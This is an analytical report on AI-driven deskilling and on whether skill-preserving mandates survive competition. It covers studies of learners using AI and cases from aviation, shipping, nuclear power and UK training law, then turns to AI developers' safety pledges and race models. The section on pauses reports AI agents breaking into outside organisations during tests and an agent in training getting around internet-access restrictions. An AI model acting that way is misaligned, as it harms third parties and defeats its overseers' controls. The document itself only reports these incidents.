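| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked it a question or two, then had it write all the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
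| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The last group did about as well on the quiz as people without AI and took no longer. This suggests employers could keep the AI and change how learners use it. But the groups were tiny, and because people chose their own way of working, the programmers who asked good questions may simply have been the keener learners.

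The experiment lasted about an hour and measured how well people learned a new skill, so it doesn't show whether an expert's skill decays. It may also understate how much speed employers lose by keeping learners away from AI. In a pilot with 20 people, the AI group was significantly faster, partly because the others got stuck on ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin gave everyone syntax hints in the main study, which removed some of the AI's advantage. The assistant was a chatbot running GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents, which do the work with less conversation, to harm learning more.

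In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers also said that with AI they spend less time reading documentation and stepping through code with a debugger, and more often lose track of what their code is supposed to do. They reported finding and fixing bugs about as often as before. If these accounts are accurate, developers are getting less practice at tracing bugs by hand, a skill they would need if the AI were unavailable.

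### What executives say

Boston Consulting Group surveyed 70 senior executives in 2026. Half said they already saw skills eroding in their organisations, and more than 60% expected this to become a serious threat within three to five years. Only one in ten companies had an organisation-wide strategy or targeted initiatives to deal with it, and a third had never explicitly discussed it.

With only 70 respondents, the true share seeing erosion could easily be anywhere from 38% to 62%, even if BCG had picked them at random. The executives were giving their impressions, and BCG does not report that any of them had tested their staff. BCG also sells advice on this kind of problem, and its article recommends six strategies, so it has a reason to make the threat look large and the response inadequate.

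Still, the gap between noticing the problem and acting on it is too wide for sampling error to explain. It would make sense if the cost of lost skill fell mostly on later managers or other firms, or if executives privately thought the skills were not worth much. However, the skills they said were eroding, such as judgement and the ability to frame problems, are the ones they rated most important.

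### Rules for and against working without AI

A few employers require some work without AI. Shell has one of the more demanding rules, which requires junior staff to frame a problem, test their assumptions and produce a first analysis before using AI. BCG reports that early results include better questions and faster progress towards independent work, but gives no figures. It also describes an Indian bank that holds an AI-free session on the first Friday of every month, and an American telecommunications company that is introducing a yearly three-day hackathon where teams build working prototypes without AI. BCG's David Martin would go further and have people take a week off AI every quarter, according to The News International's *Is AI deskilling you?*.

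None of these employers appears to have published what its rule costs, but the time is easy to estimate if we assume 230 working days a year and that each session at the bank lasts half a day. The hackathon and the bank's sessions stop ordinary work, so all of that time is lost. In a week without AI, work continues more slowly, so the time lost depends on how much the AI speeds people up.

| Rule | Share of working time | Output lost if AI doubles speed | Output lost if AI multiplies speed by ten |
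|---|---|---|---|
| Three-day hackathon each year | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Half a day each month | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| One week each quarter | 8.7% | 4.3% | 7.8% |

A firm could probably absorb the cost of the first two rules without its customers noticing. The third would be expensive in a business with thin margins, especially if rivals used AI all year. But the first two may not preserve much fallback skill. The bank's sessions consist of case discussions, design exercises and briefings, which may sharpen people's thinking but don't give them practice doing their jobs without AI. Some organisations come closer by planting false or strange AI answers in training exercises to see whether staff notice.

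AI-free rules are also hard to enforce. In one of Shen and Tamkin's early pilots, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. The researchers solved this by switching to a platform that let them record participants' screens. An employer could do the same, but would have to pay for the monitoring and put up with employees' resentment.

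Other employers, by contrast, push staff to use AI more. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, published a memo telling staff that everyone was now expected to use AI well. Teams that wanted more people first had to show why AI could not do the work, and performance reviews would include questions about AI use. The memo doesn't forbid practising by hand, but an employee who did so would work more slowly and be judged partly on AI use. At Google, AI now generates about three-quarters of new code for engineers to approve, up from about half in late 2025, according to a statement by its chief executive that Singh and colleagues cite. Those engineers get plenty of practice at reviewing code but much less at writing it.

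The two kinds of rule need not conflict, since a firm could require AI for everyday work and still set aside three days a year for working without it. But the AI-first rule also affects hiring and performance reviews, while the AI-free rules mostly set up occasional events. An exception is CNIL, the French data protection authority, a public regulator with no competitors. Its managers assess whether staff can challenge the AI's output.

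### Junior hiring

Firms also lose future fallback skill by not hiring the people who would have acquired it. Evans and colleagues warn that if AI takes over entry-level work, employers may later struggle to find experienced professionals. Juniors who are hired may also learn less. In BCG's survey, 53% of executives said junior staff were developing more slowly. Matt Beane, who studies how people learn at work, says in Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* that AI helps senior engineers work faster, but juniors lose out because they learn by working alongside them.

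The damage from hiring fewer juniors depends mostly on how long the cut lasts. Suppose 100 people a year enter a profession, train for five years and then work for thirty, so that the profession has 3,000 experts. If employers hire 20% fewer juniors for three years and then return to the old level, the profession will eventually be short 60 experts, or 2%. If the cut is permanent, the shortfall is about 3% after ten years and eventually reaches 20%.

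What juniors learn could matter more than how many are hired. If employers hire 20% fewer juniors and only half of them ever learn to work unaided, a profession that used to gain 100 capable people a year gains 40, and in the long run it has 60% fewer. An employer that keeps hiring but lets every recruit hand the work to AI may therefore do more to reduce the number of people who can take over than one that hires slightly fewer and trains them properly. A smaller number may still be enough where a core of experts can handle the urgent work.

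AI's part in the hiring cuts is contested. Those who blame it point out that young people in the occupations most exposed to AI have done worse than their older colleagues. Sceptics blame higher interest rates and the end of the hiring boom that followed the pandemic. The British survey gives the sceptics some support. Vacancies fell from 1.5 million in 2022, the highest in the series, to 939,000 in 2024, and they fell as a share of employment in every sector. The drop was especially steep in hotels and restaurants, from 7.7% to 3.5%, even though AI does not do manual work there such as cooking and making beds. But these figures cover jobs at all levels, and the interviews ended in early 2025, before the latest AI agents arrived.

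The cause of the cuts in junior hiring affects how long they will last. Employers that stopped hiring juniors because the economy was weak will probably start again when it recovers, as happened after earlier downturns, and the shortage of experts should then stay small. But a recovery gives employers no reason to start again if AI is doing the juniors' work, at least until their senior staff begin to retire.

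## Whether competence mandates hold when rivals press against them

A government can legally require employers to maintain fallback skills, so that none may save money by dropping them. The requirement must withstand employers' efforts to escape it, and a firm whose rivals are not bound by it has good reason to lobby for repeal. Four mandates outside AI have come under such pressure. They cover flight hours for American airline pilots, certificates for ships' officers, training for nuclear plant staff, and the training that British employers had to provide during the 2008 to 2009 recession.

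A mandate can erode in five ways:

- Repeal: the legislature or regulator removes the duty.
- Exemption: the duty remains, but some people or firms no longer have to meet it in full.
- Delay: the duty exists in law, but the regulator postpones the start date or fails to issue the details.
- Weak inspection: the duty applies to everyone, but inspectors catch few of those who ignore it.
- Compliance on paper only: the employer has the right documents, but its staff still can't do the job.

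Repeal is the only one of these ways to weaken a mandate that outsiders will reliably notice. The others can take away most of a rule's effect while its wording stays the same for decades. But they aren't always concessions to reluctant employers. Part of the long delay before the 2013 simulator rule took effect gave airlines time to upgrade simulators that could not reproduce a stall.

### The 1,500-hour rule

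The Colgan Air crash of 2009 also led to stricter experience requirements for airline first officers. The FAA set up a committee to advise on their qualifications, but Congress passed a law in August 2010, before the committee had reported. From August 2013, every first officer at a US airline had to hold the airline transport pilot certificate that captains already needed, which normally requires 1,500 flight hours.

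From the start, the law let the FAA accept fewer flight hours from pilots who had taken certain academic courses, provided the courses would improve safety more than the missing hours. The final rule, FAA (2013), created a restricted certificate for military pilots and graduates with aviation degrees. According to GAO's *Aviation Workforce* (2026), graduates with a bachelor's degree and enough aviation coursework need 1,000 hours, and those with an associate's degree need 1,250. The FAA estimated that the certificate requirement would cost $6.4 billion and that the reduced-hour exemptions would save $2.3 billion of that, or 36%.

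It is much less clear whether the hours make flying safer. The FAA's cost table lists "No Identifiable Accident Benefits" for the certificate requirement. The FAA added two requirements of its own, a course that includes simulator training and a qualification on the specific aircraft the pilot will fly. It estimated their cost at $313 million and their benefits at $577 million. Both Colgan pilots had well over 1,500 hours, so the hours requirement would not have kept either out of the cockpit.

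Flight hours are also a rough measure of manual skill. Many pilots build hours by teaching beginners in light aircraft, where they spend much of the time watching their students fly. These aircraft fly far below the altitudes at which the crew of Air France 447 got into trouble.

Supporters of the 1,500-hour rule, including the Air Line Pilots Association, the largest US pilots' union, point out that very few passengers died on US airlines in the decade after the Colgan crash. But airlines also changed their training, rest rules and safety reporting in those years, and nobody can say how much the 1,500-hour rule contributed. The union has a financial interest in the rule, because pilots earn more when they are scarce.

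Regional airlines had the most to gain from loosening the flight-hour requirement, since they hire most new first officers. In 2022 Republic Airways, a large regional carrier, asked the FAA to let graduates of its own academy qualify with 750 hours, the minimum for military pilots. The FAA refused. Pilots were very scarce at the time. The larger airlines had offered pilots early retirement during the pandemic, then hired more than 15,000 in 2021 and 2022, many of them from regional airlines. One large airline told GAO that it had to withdraw its regional service from 29 airports in 2022.

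The pilot shortage eased while the rule stayed in place. Regional airlines raised average pay for first-year first officers from about $52 an hour in 2021 to $93 in 2024, after adjusting for inflation. For a pilot paid for 900 hours a year, the increase comes to about $37,000. The FAA issued 9,513 new airline transport certificates in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2017, and the large airlines slowed their hiring, partly because aircraft deliveries were late. By December 2025, the airlines that GAO consulted said they had enough pilots for their planned schedules.

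In 2024 Congress ordered the FAA to set requirements for a new programme in which airlines can help train candidates for the restricted certificate. The requirements were due that November, but the FAA had not published them as of February 2026. Congress intended the programme to increase the supply of pilots, so the delay has held back help for the airlines. The 1,500-hour requirement was still in force in April 2026.

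The rule may have lasted partly because it covers nearly every competitor. Foreign airlines can't carry passengers between two American cities, so a regional airline doesn't lose domestic passengers to a foreign one that hires less experienced first officers. But operators of small aircraft work under different rules, and can fly up to 30 passengers on demand with a first officer who doesn't hold the airline certificate.

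Another likely reason is that aspiring pilots bear much of the cost, and they have less influence in Washington than airlines do. Airlines paid more only when pilots became scarce, and then they lobbied harder.

### Seafarers' certificates

Competition between countries is a much worse problem in shipping. Owners can register a ship in a country they have no other connection to. That country, called the flag state, earns fees and becomes responsible for enforcing standards on board. If a flag state insists on expensive crews, owners may register their ships elsewhere.

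Until 1978, each government set its own standards for seafarers. The STCW Convention, which governments adopted that year, was the first international agreement on seafarers' training, certification and watchkeeping. But it told governments to certify candidates who qualified "to the satisfaction of the Administration", meaning the government's own maritime authority, so a lax authority could apply a low standard. The vagueness of such phrases was one reason governments rewrote the convention in 1995, according to *International Convention on Standards of Training, Certification and Watchkeeping for Seafarers (STCW)*, a history by the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency.

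The 1995 version set out the required skills in detail. It also required governments to report to the IMO on how they trained and certified seafarers. Governments that satisfied a panel of experts went on a "white list", which had 102 countries by November 2001, according to the ship insurer Steamship Mutual. The panels rely on information the governments send in, which is a weaker check than visiting the training schools.

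Some of the pressure for stricter rules came from shipowners. Ship Technology quotes the International Chamber of Shipping, their trade body, as saying it led the industry's requests for the 1995 revision. Owners who already paid for competent crews had good reason to want their competitors to bear the same costs. Similarly, the firm bound by the rule in the two-firm game would rather have its rival bound too than have the rule repealed.

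Forged certificates let owners and seafarers avoid the rules without changing them. For a study the IMO received in 2001, researchers in Cardiff sent questionnaires to 97 maritime authorities. Of the 54 that replied, about 21 reported a total of 12,635 forgeries, but one authority in South East Asia accounted for 12,000 of them (IMO's *Fraudulent Certificates*). The other 20 or so averaged about 30 each. An IMO paper on the study suggested that many authorities were probably not checking certificates properly. Of the 22 employers surveyed, 82% had come across forged certificates in the previous five years.

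A certificate can also be fraudulent even when the right office issued it. SuperyachtNews reports that British accident investigators found two officers on one ship with fraudulent certificates from employees of Panama's maritime authority, who were working with a training organisation in Turkey. An inspector who called Panama to check the certificates might have been told they were genuine. According to The Maritime Executive's *India Targets Fake Seafarer Training Certificates in Sudden Crackdown*, the Indian government says some recruitment agencies offered fraudulent certificates to sailors who signed up, and about 80% of India's seafarers work on foreign-flagged ships. Governments strengthened the convention's measures against fraud in 2010, but IMO still says governments report a large number of fraudulent certificates.

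Port inspection is the convention's main defence against a lax flag state. A ship has to call at ports to earn money, and the port's government can board it, check the crew's papers and detain it, whichever flag it flies. In 2001 a British minister told Parliament that inspectors checked at least a quarter of the foreign ships visiting UK ports, and that the checks covered the crew's qualifications (Hansard). Governments share the work through regional agreements, such as the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU) for Europe and the North Atlantic.

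From September to November 2022, inspectors under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (MoU) used ten questions to check crews on 4,112 ships. Paris MoU's *Report of the 2022 Concentrated Inspection Campaign (CIC) on STCW* (2023) found that the captain and officers had valid certificates on 99.6% of ships. On 98.2%, the flag state had properly recognised certificates from other countries. Newly joined crew knew their routine and emergency duties on 97.7% of the ships where inspectors asked. Records of rest hours were the weakest area, with 95.5% in order.

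These encouraging figures probably overstate compliance. The inspectors had announced the campaign well in advance, so owners had time to put their papers in order. A good forgery would have counted as a valid certificate. Most of the ten questions concerned documents, and only those about duties and a common working language tested what the crew could do.

Inspectors recorded 571 faults on these subjects during the campaign, compared with 200 in the same months of 2021. They found 182 problems with rest records, up from 22. Some of the increase came from inspections returning to normal after the pandemic, but the eightfold rise in rest-record problems suggests that routine inspections had been missing many of them.

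Detention can deter an owner only if inspectors are good at spotting bad certificates. Suppose an owner saves $20,000 a year by hiring an officer with a forged certificate, and a detention would cost $50,000 in lost business. If inspectors board the ship once a year, hiring the officer loses money only if they have more than a 40% chance of spotting the forgery. West P&I's *STCW Fraudulent Certification*, a warning from a ship insurer, describes a port inspection that did find that the captain of a very large oil tanker was unqualified and had fraudulent papers.

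In the 2022 campaign, the Paris inspectors found faults across flags with good and bad safety records, roughly in proportion to the number of ships each had in the region. If competition between flag states were eroding standards, ships under the laxest flags should have had the worst results. The finding therefore counts somewhat against a race to the bottom, at least among ships that visit European ports, though owners may send their worst ships elsewhere.

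### Nuclear operators

In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, large volumes of cooling water escaped, and the reactor partly melted down. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls the operators' performance a major contributor to the severity of the accident (NRC). It afterwards added simulator tests to the examination for an operator's licence. Licensed operators must now also pass an operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years. Few other mandates repeatedly test whether people can handle a plant when something has gone wrong.

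The wider rule on training took much longer. In January 1983 a new law gave the NRC twelve months to issue regulations or guidance on training for operators and other plant staff. The NRC's staff drafted a binding rule in February 1984, and the industry fought it. Plant owners had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident, and it was already accrediting their training programmes. INPO's retiring president warned that a government rule would "bring most of the industry accreditation effort to a halt". Owners also argued that under a binding rule companies would do only the legal minimum.

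According to NRC's *Training and Qualification*, the commissioners adopted most of the industry's position in 1985. They endorsed INPO's accreditation and promised not to impose new training rules for two years if the industry kept its word. A departing commissioner, Victor Gilinsky, had already complained that the industry was "not yet capable of policing its members". By early 1986, INPO had accredited 131 programmes at 31 sites, and its president said it would publicly name companies that missed its deadlines.

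The campaign group Public Citizen sued, and in April 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that a policy statement did not meet the law's requirement for binding instructions. The NRC's staff drafted another rule. The commissioners unanimously rejected it as too prescriptive and asked for one that matched what INPO already required. The final rule took effect in 1993, and plants had until that November to comply, nearly eleven years after Congress set a twelve-month deadline.

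The industry obtained a long delay and a rule that required no change to its accredited programmes. But most plants had improved their training in the meantime. The NRC's staff observed accreditation visits, audited eight companies, and concluded in 1987 that the industry was making progress.

Plant owners worked at this without a binding rule because they suffer from one another's accidents. After Three Mile Island, they all faced new regulations and a more hostile public. Suppose an accident at one company would cost each of 50 others $100 million, and inspecting that company would cut the yearly chance of an accident from 1% to 0.5%. The inspections would save the 50 companies an average of $25 million a year in total, or $500,000 each. That is too little for any one of them to pay for the inspections alone, so it makes sense for them to share the cost of an inspectorate.

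Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* takes its title from this shared risk, and its publisher says it describes the "surprising success of self-regulation" in the industry. INPO sends teams to review each plant and follows up on the weaknesses they find. The trade site Reliabilityweb reports that INPO also ranks plants from best to worst at a closed annual meeting of their chief executives. The executive whose plant comes last has to face the people who would suffer from its mistakes.

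The NRC can act if that pressure fails, because no plant can run without a licence from the agency. It observes INPO's accreditation work and inspects training when a plant's staff seem to be performing worse. If INPO's accrediting board puts a training programme on probation, the NRC reviews the reasons but doesn't automatically find the plant in breach, since accreditation sets a higher standard than the law.

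Much of INPO's work is confidential, so outsiders find it hard to judge how strict INPO is. Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Importance of Nuclear Training* describes one embarrassing failure, at the Brunswick plant in November 2011. Workers restarting a reactor saw signs that cooling water was leaking, and made the leak worse by raising the power. After Three Mile Island, an NRC panel warned that a review of training would have limited effect while each company judged whether its own training was adequate. The work at the time also concentrated on routine operation and left abnormal conditions, where fallback skill matters most, to the companies.

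Nuclear power is a weak test of whether mandates survive competition, however. In the 1980s most American utilities were local monopolies, and state regulators usually let them recover reasonable costs from customers. A company that trained its operators well could pass the cost on to customers and had no nearby rival to undercut its prices.

### Training floors in the recession

British employers had a much stronger financial reason to cut training in 2008 and 2009, but most kept it going. The survey evidence for this comes mainly from Felstead, Green and Jewson, who also interviewed managers about the employers' reasons. They spoke to managers at 60 private and 45 public employers in 2010, then interviewed 72 of them again in late 2011 and early 2012.

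Felstead and colleagues call training that an employer cannot drop and stay in business a "training floor". Managers mentioned five things that created one:

- legal duties
- the skills needed to keep production going
- shortages of skilled people
- competition on quality
- management's use of training to motivate and discipline staff

Legal duties to train staff were widespread. A petroleum services company said its basic training was "pretty well non-negotiable". A firm that fits out commercial premises said most building sites would not admit workers without a card showing they had the required training. A health care company said its regulator required a minimum amount of training, whatever the cost, and its nurses and physiotherapists had to keep training to stay registered. A law firm had to keep running its courses on money laundering.

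A legal minimum for training protects only the training it requires. Some low-skill manufacturers had to provide little beyond health and safety or first aid. One packaging company had stopped all spending on training and described itself as in "survival mode". Among private employers in England whose main goal was profit, 35% had trained nobody in the year before the 2009 survey. They were not necessarily breaking the law, since staff may not need retraining every year, but the figure shows how little the law can require.

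Employers also met their duties more cheaply by moving courses in-house, using their own staff as trainers and relying more on online learning, which several called "training smarter". A firm could train as many people as before while giving each of them less training. A legal duty based on the number of people trained does little to prevent this unless it also specifies what they must be able to do afterwards.

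Some training floors didn't come from the law. Supermarkets audited their food suppliers and demanded more training than the law did, and one supplier said that a supermarket wouldn't think twice about going elsewhere. A construction equipment company kept its apprenticeships going out of self-interest while it made staff redundant, because it had stopped them in an earlier recession and regretted it some years later.

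Competition could push training up as well as down. A supplier that cut food safety training risked losing its largest customer, which could inspect the factory. Airline passengers have no such power over how an airline trains its pilots.

The interviews show that employers believed they could not cut training required by law, but not how much training the law preserved, because there was no comparable group of employers without legal duties. Most of the managers interviewed were also responsible for staff and training, which may have made them keen to describe training as essential. Hardly any of the training they described concerned working without automation, so the main lesson for fallback skills is that a legal duty can protect a training budget when money is short.

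### What the surviving mandates had in common

| Mandate | Who pays | Who inspects | Which rivals it covers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 flight hours | Mostly trainees, then airlines through higher pay | FAA | US airlines, except operators of small aircraft | In force since 2013, with exemptions from the start |
| Seafarers' certificates | Seafarers and shipowners | Flag states and port inspectors | Nearly all ships that call at foreign ports | Stricter in 1995 and 2010, but forgery persists |
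| Nuclear training | Plant owners, who could usually charge customers | INPO and the NRC | All US nuclear plants | Nearly ten years late, then binding |
| Legally required training in Britain | Employers | Regulators and some customers | Employers in Britain, but not foreign rivals | Most employers interviewed kept it during the recession |

None of the four mandates was repealed. The mandate on pilots' hours included exemptions, and the nuclear rule had the worst delay. The mandate on seafarers' certificates was weakened by both poor inspection and false paperwork. In Britain, the risk was that training would become thinner while still satisfying the law.

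All four mandates covered most of the competitors that mattered. This was easiest where the law could exclude foreign firms from the market, as with domestic flights. The shipping mandate achieved this without a world government because ships have to enter other countries' ports. Foreign manufacturers did not have to follow British training law, but their cheaper goods seem to have put more pressure on optional training than on the legal minimum.

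Authorities could also stop the work quickly. An airline can't roster a first officer who lacks the certificate, a port can detain a ship, and the NRC can shut down a plant. These penalties can apply before any accident happens, and they cost the operator money immediately. The British law firm and health care company also needed their regulators' approval to stay in business.

Each mandate had supporters who gained from it, which made it harder to repeal. Pilots earned more because they were scarce. Good shipowners wanted to stop bad ones from undercutting them, and nuclear companies feared one another's accidents. A rule that only benefits future accident victims would have fewer people to defend it, since nobody knows who those victims will be.

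The mandates that inspectors could enforce most easily were also the least informative about skill. An inspector can read a logbook or a certificate in minutes, but finding out whether someone can fly without airspeed readings or navigate without GPS takes much longer. A regulator short of staff will tend to check the document, and the employer will make sure it is in order. Of the four mandates, only the nuclear one regularly requires people to deal with a failure in a simulator under observation. The other three could stay in force for decades while the ability they were supposed to protect declined.

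Four cases can't show which of these features kept the mandates in force. In all four, the rule survived long enough to become well known, and a mandate that failed in its second year would be harder to find. Even a search for abandoned mandates would have to separate those that competition ended from those that were dropped for good reason, since the clearest repeal in aviation, that of the spin test in 1949, happened mainly because practicing spins was killing pilots.

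There is also no comparable case without enforcement. The 1995 changes to seafarers' training introduced detailed standards, reporting and stronger port inspection at about the same time, so we can't tell which one helped. Nuclear companies had government inspectors, an industry body, a recent disaster and captive customers all at once. If one of those had been missing, the training might have lasted just as well, or it might have collapsed.

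The competitive pressure was also fairly mild. A regional airline that hired cheaper first officers, or a shipowner with a forged certificate on board, would have saved some money and perhaps won a few customers. Neither could realistically have taken the whole market by dropping the training a year before its competitors.

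## AI developers and states: would a competence mandate survive a race

In an AI race, firms or states gain by developing or deploying AI sooner than their rivals. A lead of a few months could be worth far more to them than to an airline or a shipowner, so any rule that slows them down would come under heavier pressure. No government has yet required AI developers or their customers to keep a stated level of unaided skill, so the closest evidence is how AI companies have treated other safety measures that take time or money.

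### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause before the pledge had ever required it to do so. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the reason as a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

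Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in an announcement the same day. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. The models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove it was high either. Slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had arrived. The political climate in the United States had also turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the stronger safeguards alone. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

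The pledge was weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that a footnote in the earlier policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a threshold without equivalent ones. They had already thought it unlikely that the company would pause. They add that declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare it. An employer under a competence mandate would have a similar reason to make its staff's tests easy.

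Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, having introduced them alone at reasonable cost. It still promises to delay development if it has a significant lead over its competitors, or if it has strong evidence that all of them have contained the risk but has not yet matched them. Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May 2026.

Anthropic therefore kept the safeguards whose burden it knew it could bear and dropped a pledge whose eventual burden had no limit. A rule that people must spend a fixed share of their hours working without AI resembles the safeguards it kept. If the rule instead covered a share of tasks, its burden could grow, making it more like the pledge Anthropic dropped.

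### Pauses after accidents

Anthropic and OpenAI nonetheless paused some work later in 2026, while their rivals were free to continue. In July, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI announced a broader pause in September after an agent in training got around restrictions on internet access.

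Anthropic's models breached three organisations during badly configured tests. The company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down enough for safety research and institutions to catch up. Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that, according to the news agency ANI. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk also supported the call.

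These pauses are evidence that a firm in a race may slow down even when its rivals don't. But they followed break-ins that outsiders could see, and most lasted only weeks. If a company lets its staff lose the skills to work without AI, outsiders see no failure until the AI is unavailable.

OpenAI's September pause covered training and testing, and also running its most capable models with tools such as web browsers. A company that switches off its own AI needs people who can carry on without it. Suppose AI triples a research team's output. Without it, a fully skilled team produces a third of its usual output, and a team that has lost half its skill produces a sixth. During a two-week pause, the first team loses about nine days of output and the second nearly twelve. Fallback skill therefore reduces the output a developer loses by pausing, which gives people who want pauses a reason to support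 a competence mandate too.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, describes four layers of controls that each company agreed to set up:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave
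- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the results

The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. It doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI or require them to publish audit results. The signatories agreed that turning the steps into law might eventually make sense. In November, Gan still described the accord as voluntary.

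None of the four layers requires a company to keep its people able to work without AI. An auditor could add a test, for example by having engineers fix a fault with the AI switched off, but a signatory could refuse it without breaking the accord.

### When two firms hold back

Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. In their model, each firm chooses at every moment how fast to advance, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises.

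Suppose the disaster rate is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety, and the firms discount the future at rate *r*. If both start level with safety, the value of each firm, as a multiple of its current profit, is

1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) if both keep pace with safety

1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ) if both race

Pacing is worth more when λ exceeds (1 − *g*)(α − β). In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1, *r* is 3 and *g* is 0.5. If λ is 0.9, each firm is worth 0.40 when both pace and 0.34 when both race.

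Firms might race anyway, because a firm that slows down while its rival races gives up its lead for only a short period of safety. Racing remains an equilibrium unless λ exceeds (1 − *g*)α.

| Disaster rate in the example | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Race |
| 0.5 to 1 | Race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 1 | Can pace, and racing whatever happens is no longer an equilibrium |

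Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. If each firm learns about its rival's models only when they are released, a firm can race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. With the values above, pacing survives if the delay in learning about a rival's progress is at most 0.61 units of time. If λ is 0.6 instead of 0.9, the longest tolerable delay falls to 0.09. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. These evaluators would notice a large training run much sooner than a decline in engineers' debugging skills.

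The firms in this model hold back because a disaster ruins both of them. When one firm loses its fallback skill, its rivals usually aren't ruined too. If one hospital software company can't work during an outage, its customers may move to a rival. The model fits better when many firms depend on the same AI and a single fault stops them all, though even then each firm could hope to be the one still working.

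The model has only two firms, and safety research advances at the same speed whatever they do. The firms care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms cared about harm to everyone else.

### Three labs racing for a prize

In Gan's model, three AI labs compete for a commercial prize. The race begins when AI can do the work of machine learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Moving faster raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy all three labs' prospects.

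A month's delay gives safety research time to reduce the hazard, meaning the risk that builds up over the race. A racing lab accepts that delay only if it lowers the total hazard by at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what the labs stand to gain. With three labs, *r* at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the formula gives 0.0075 + 0.075, or 0.0825. Under a common rule that slows all the labs together, nobody loses ground, so a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the hazard by just 0.0025. (A total hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe.)

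| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If one lab alone slows to the common-rule level, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one the common rule achieves.

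These figures are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that the labs would spend 50% on capability, so the model isn't evidence that real labs race this hard. If the chance of catastrophe in a full race is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a much smaller gain. The model also leaves out what labs earn from customers during the race.

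Safety spending alone can leave a high risk of catastrophe if labs respond by racing harder. In Gan's model, when every lab raises its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the labs also raise their capability share from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 53.6%. Gan expects the White House accord to have a similar weakness, because its audits could make AI safer without reducing what each lab stands to gain from speed.

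The same numbers give a rough estimate of what a competence mandate would cost a lab. Suppose researchers must spend 5% of their hours working without AI, and their time is what limits progress. Even if those hours produced nothing, an 18-month race would take only about a month longer. If only one lab loses that month, its chance of winning falls from 33.3% to 31.7%. For a prize of $100 billion, that is an expected loss of about $1.6 billion. If the mandate slows all three labs equally, their chances stay the same, and each loses about $83 million because the prize arrives a month later.

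A lab would therefore have a strong reason to fight a mandate that bound it alone, and about a twentieth as much reason if the mandate also bound its rivals. The lab would lose less progress if its AI kept working while the researchers practised. As AI does more of the research, people's hours limit progress less, so setting some aside for practice delays the work less.

### When competition raises safety spending

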